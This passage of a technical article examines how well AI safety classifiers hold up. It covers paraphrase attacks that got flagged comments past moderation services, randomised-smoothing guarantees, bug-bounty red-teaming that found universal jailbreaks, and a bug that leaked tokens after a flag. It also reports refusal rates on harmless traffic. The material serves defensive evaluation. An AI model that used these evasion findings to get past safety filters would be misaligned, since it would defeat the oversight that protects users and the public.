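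Rewording a comment can be enough to get it past a safety classifier. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase comments that commercial moderation services had flagged. Three of the services, from OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai, then let most of the paraphrases through. Some of these new decisions may have been right, because a paraphrase can soften a comment. The study also tested older versions of the services.

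### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and flags the input if a large enough share q of the copies is flagged. With q at 50%, this is a majority vote. Like the method for recovering a gradient in the first section, smoothing averages the step over noise, but it adds the noise to the input and does the averaging when the filter is in use.

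The averaging limits how quickly the result can change. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the classifier flags a share p of the copies, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share to the matching point on a standard bell curve. The flag then survives any change smaller than

s · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

This is the earlier distance formula, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the logit, Φ⁻¹(q) as the threshold and L = 1/s. This L is known exactly, unlike that of a large network. With s = 0.5 and p = 99%, the distance is 1.16 for q = 50% and 0.52 for q = 90%, so requiring a larger share of the vote again reduces the protection.

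Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so text versions of randomized smoothing mask or replace words at random. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach for text classification and text safety, and *CluCERT* (2025) replaces some words with similar ones. The guarantee for masking depends on the share of tokens the attacker controls (*SMSR*, 2026).

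For example, suppose each copy keeps 10 random words of a 100-word text. If an attacker replaces three words, 73% of the copies contain none of them and get the same decision as before. The share of flagged copies can therefore fall by at most 27 percentage points, so if 90% were flagged before the attack, the majority vote still flags the text. The same calculation guarantees a flag after four replacements but not five. If the filter requires 70% of the copies to be flagged, the guarantee holds for only two.

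A paraphrase changes most of the words, so this guarantee doesn't cover the attacks that matter most for a safety filter. The classifier also has to recognise harm from a tenth of the text. The method takes a lot of compute, especially for probes, which need 100 extra runs of the protected model to score 100 altered copies.

### What red-teamers found

Red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system so its developer can fix it, tests the whole filter against attackers who adapt. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all questions. No participant's strategy got answers to all ten questions with even half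 the detail an unprotected model gives.

This prototype refused far more harmless requests than would be acceptable in a product, so the result from human testers doesn't show how well the filter would have held up at a usable threshold. In automated tests, the later version, with the 0.38-point increase in refusals mentioned in the first section, refused over 95% of new attack attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

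Cunningham and colleagues later compared how four systems held up against human attackers. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single strategy got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
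| Exchange classifier: reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the last-generation and production systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time if the queries were independent. They aren't, because each participant sends many.

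The conditions also changed. The four systems protected three different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little. For the last two systems, they raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. Most of these changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the newer systems' results more impressive. However, a per-query rate also depends on how many queries participants use on each idea.

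Bounty participants found four strategies that worked on all eight questions against the last-generation system, one against the exchange classifier and none against the other two systems. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with much effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds nothing shows that evasion is difficult for its participants, but doesn't rule it out.

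#### Two refusal rates for the older system

Cunningham and colleagues give the older system's refusal rate as 0.38% in the text and 0.073% in the table, without explaining that the figures describe different classifiers. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, reported in the 2025 paper for classifiers that targeted chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.073% on a rebuilt version of the same two-classifier design in the first week after deployment. The rebuilt version's thresholds flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

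Chance can't explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.073% would give about 4 refusals in 5,000 conversations, not 19. Comparing 0.38% with the production system's 0.05% suggests that refusals fell by almost nine-tenths. They fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt system, which is also the one the red-teamers attacked.

#### Adaptive attacks on the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on existing jailbreaks and on automated red-teaming, neither of which they used in training. They conclude that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks" and cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Despite this limitation, Google DeepMind deployed probes based on this research.

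This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because Kramár and colleagues' probes read only the prompt, while Anthropic's newer classifiers also read the answer as the model writes it. The measures also differ. Finding a working attack can take 30 hours, as it did against the production system, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

### What changed between the systems

Few of these gains come from the loss or the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues reused their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training, and set both systems' thresholds by the same WildChat rule. The main change was that one classifier now evaluated the prompt and answer together. The vulnerability rate and the refusal rate both halved. Changing the threshold alone can't lower both, so the gains came mostly from the added context, and perhaps from the larger model that now checked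 the answers.

The two-stage cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4 but left the vulnerability rate unchanged. The production system then combined a probe with a separate classifier. These two ranked recorded attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so each could catch attacks that the other missed. But the production system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade, so some of its lower vulnerability rate may come from flagging more.

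Training data also contributed to robustness. The training set for *Constitutional Classifiers* included translations, paraphrases and automatically generated attacks, a form of adversarial training without a search for the worst case. Ordinary software bugs can matter more than all of these factors. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype turned out to be a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

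The clearest evidence that the loss itself improves robustness is the probe ablation described earlier. Softmax weighting lowered the success rate of recorded attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate, but the attackers weren't responding to the probes under test. There is even less evidence on how thresholds affect robustness to human attack, because Cunningham and colleagues tested each system at only one setting. Having the same red-teamers attack one classifier at two or three thresholds would measure how much protection is lost with each reduction in false alarms.
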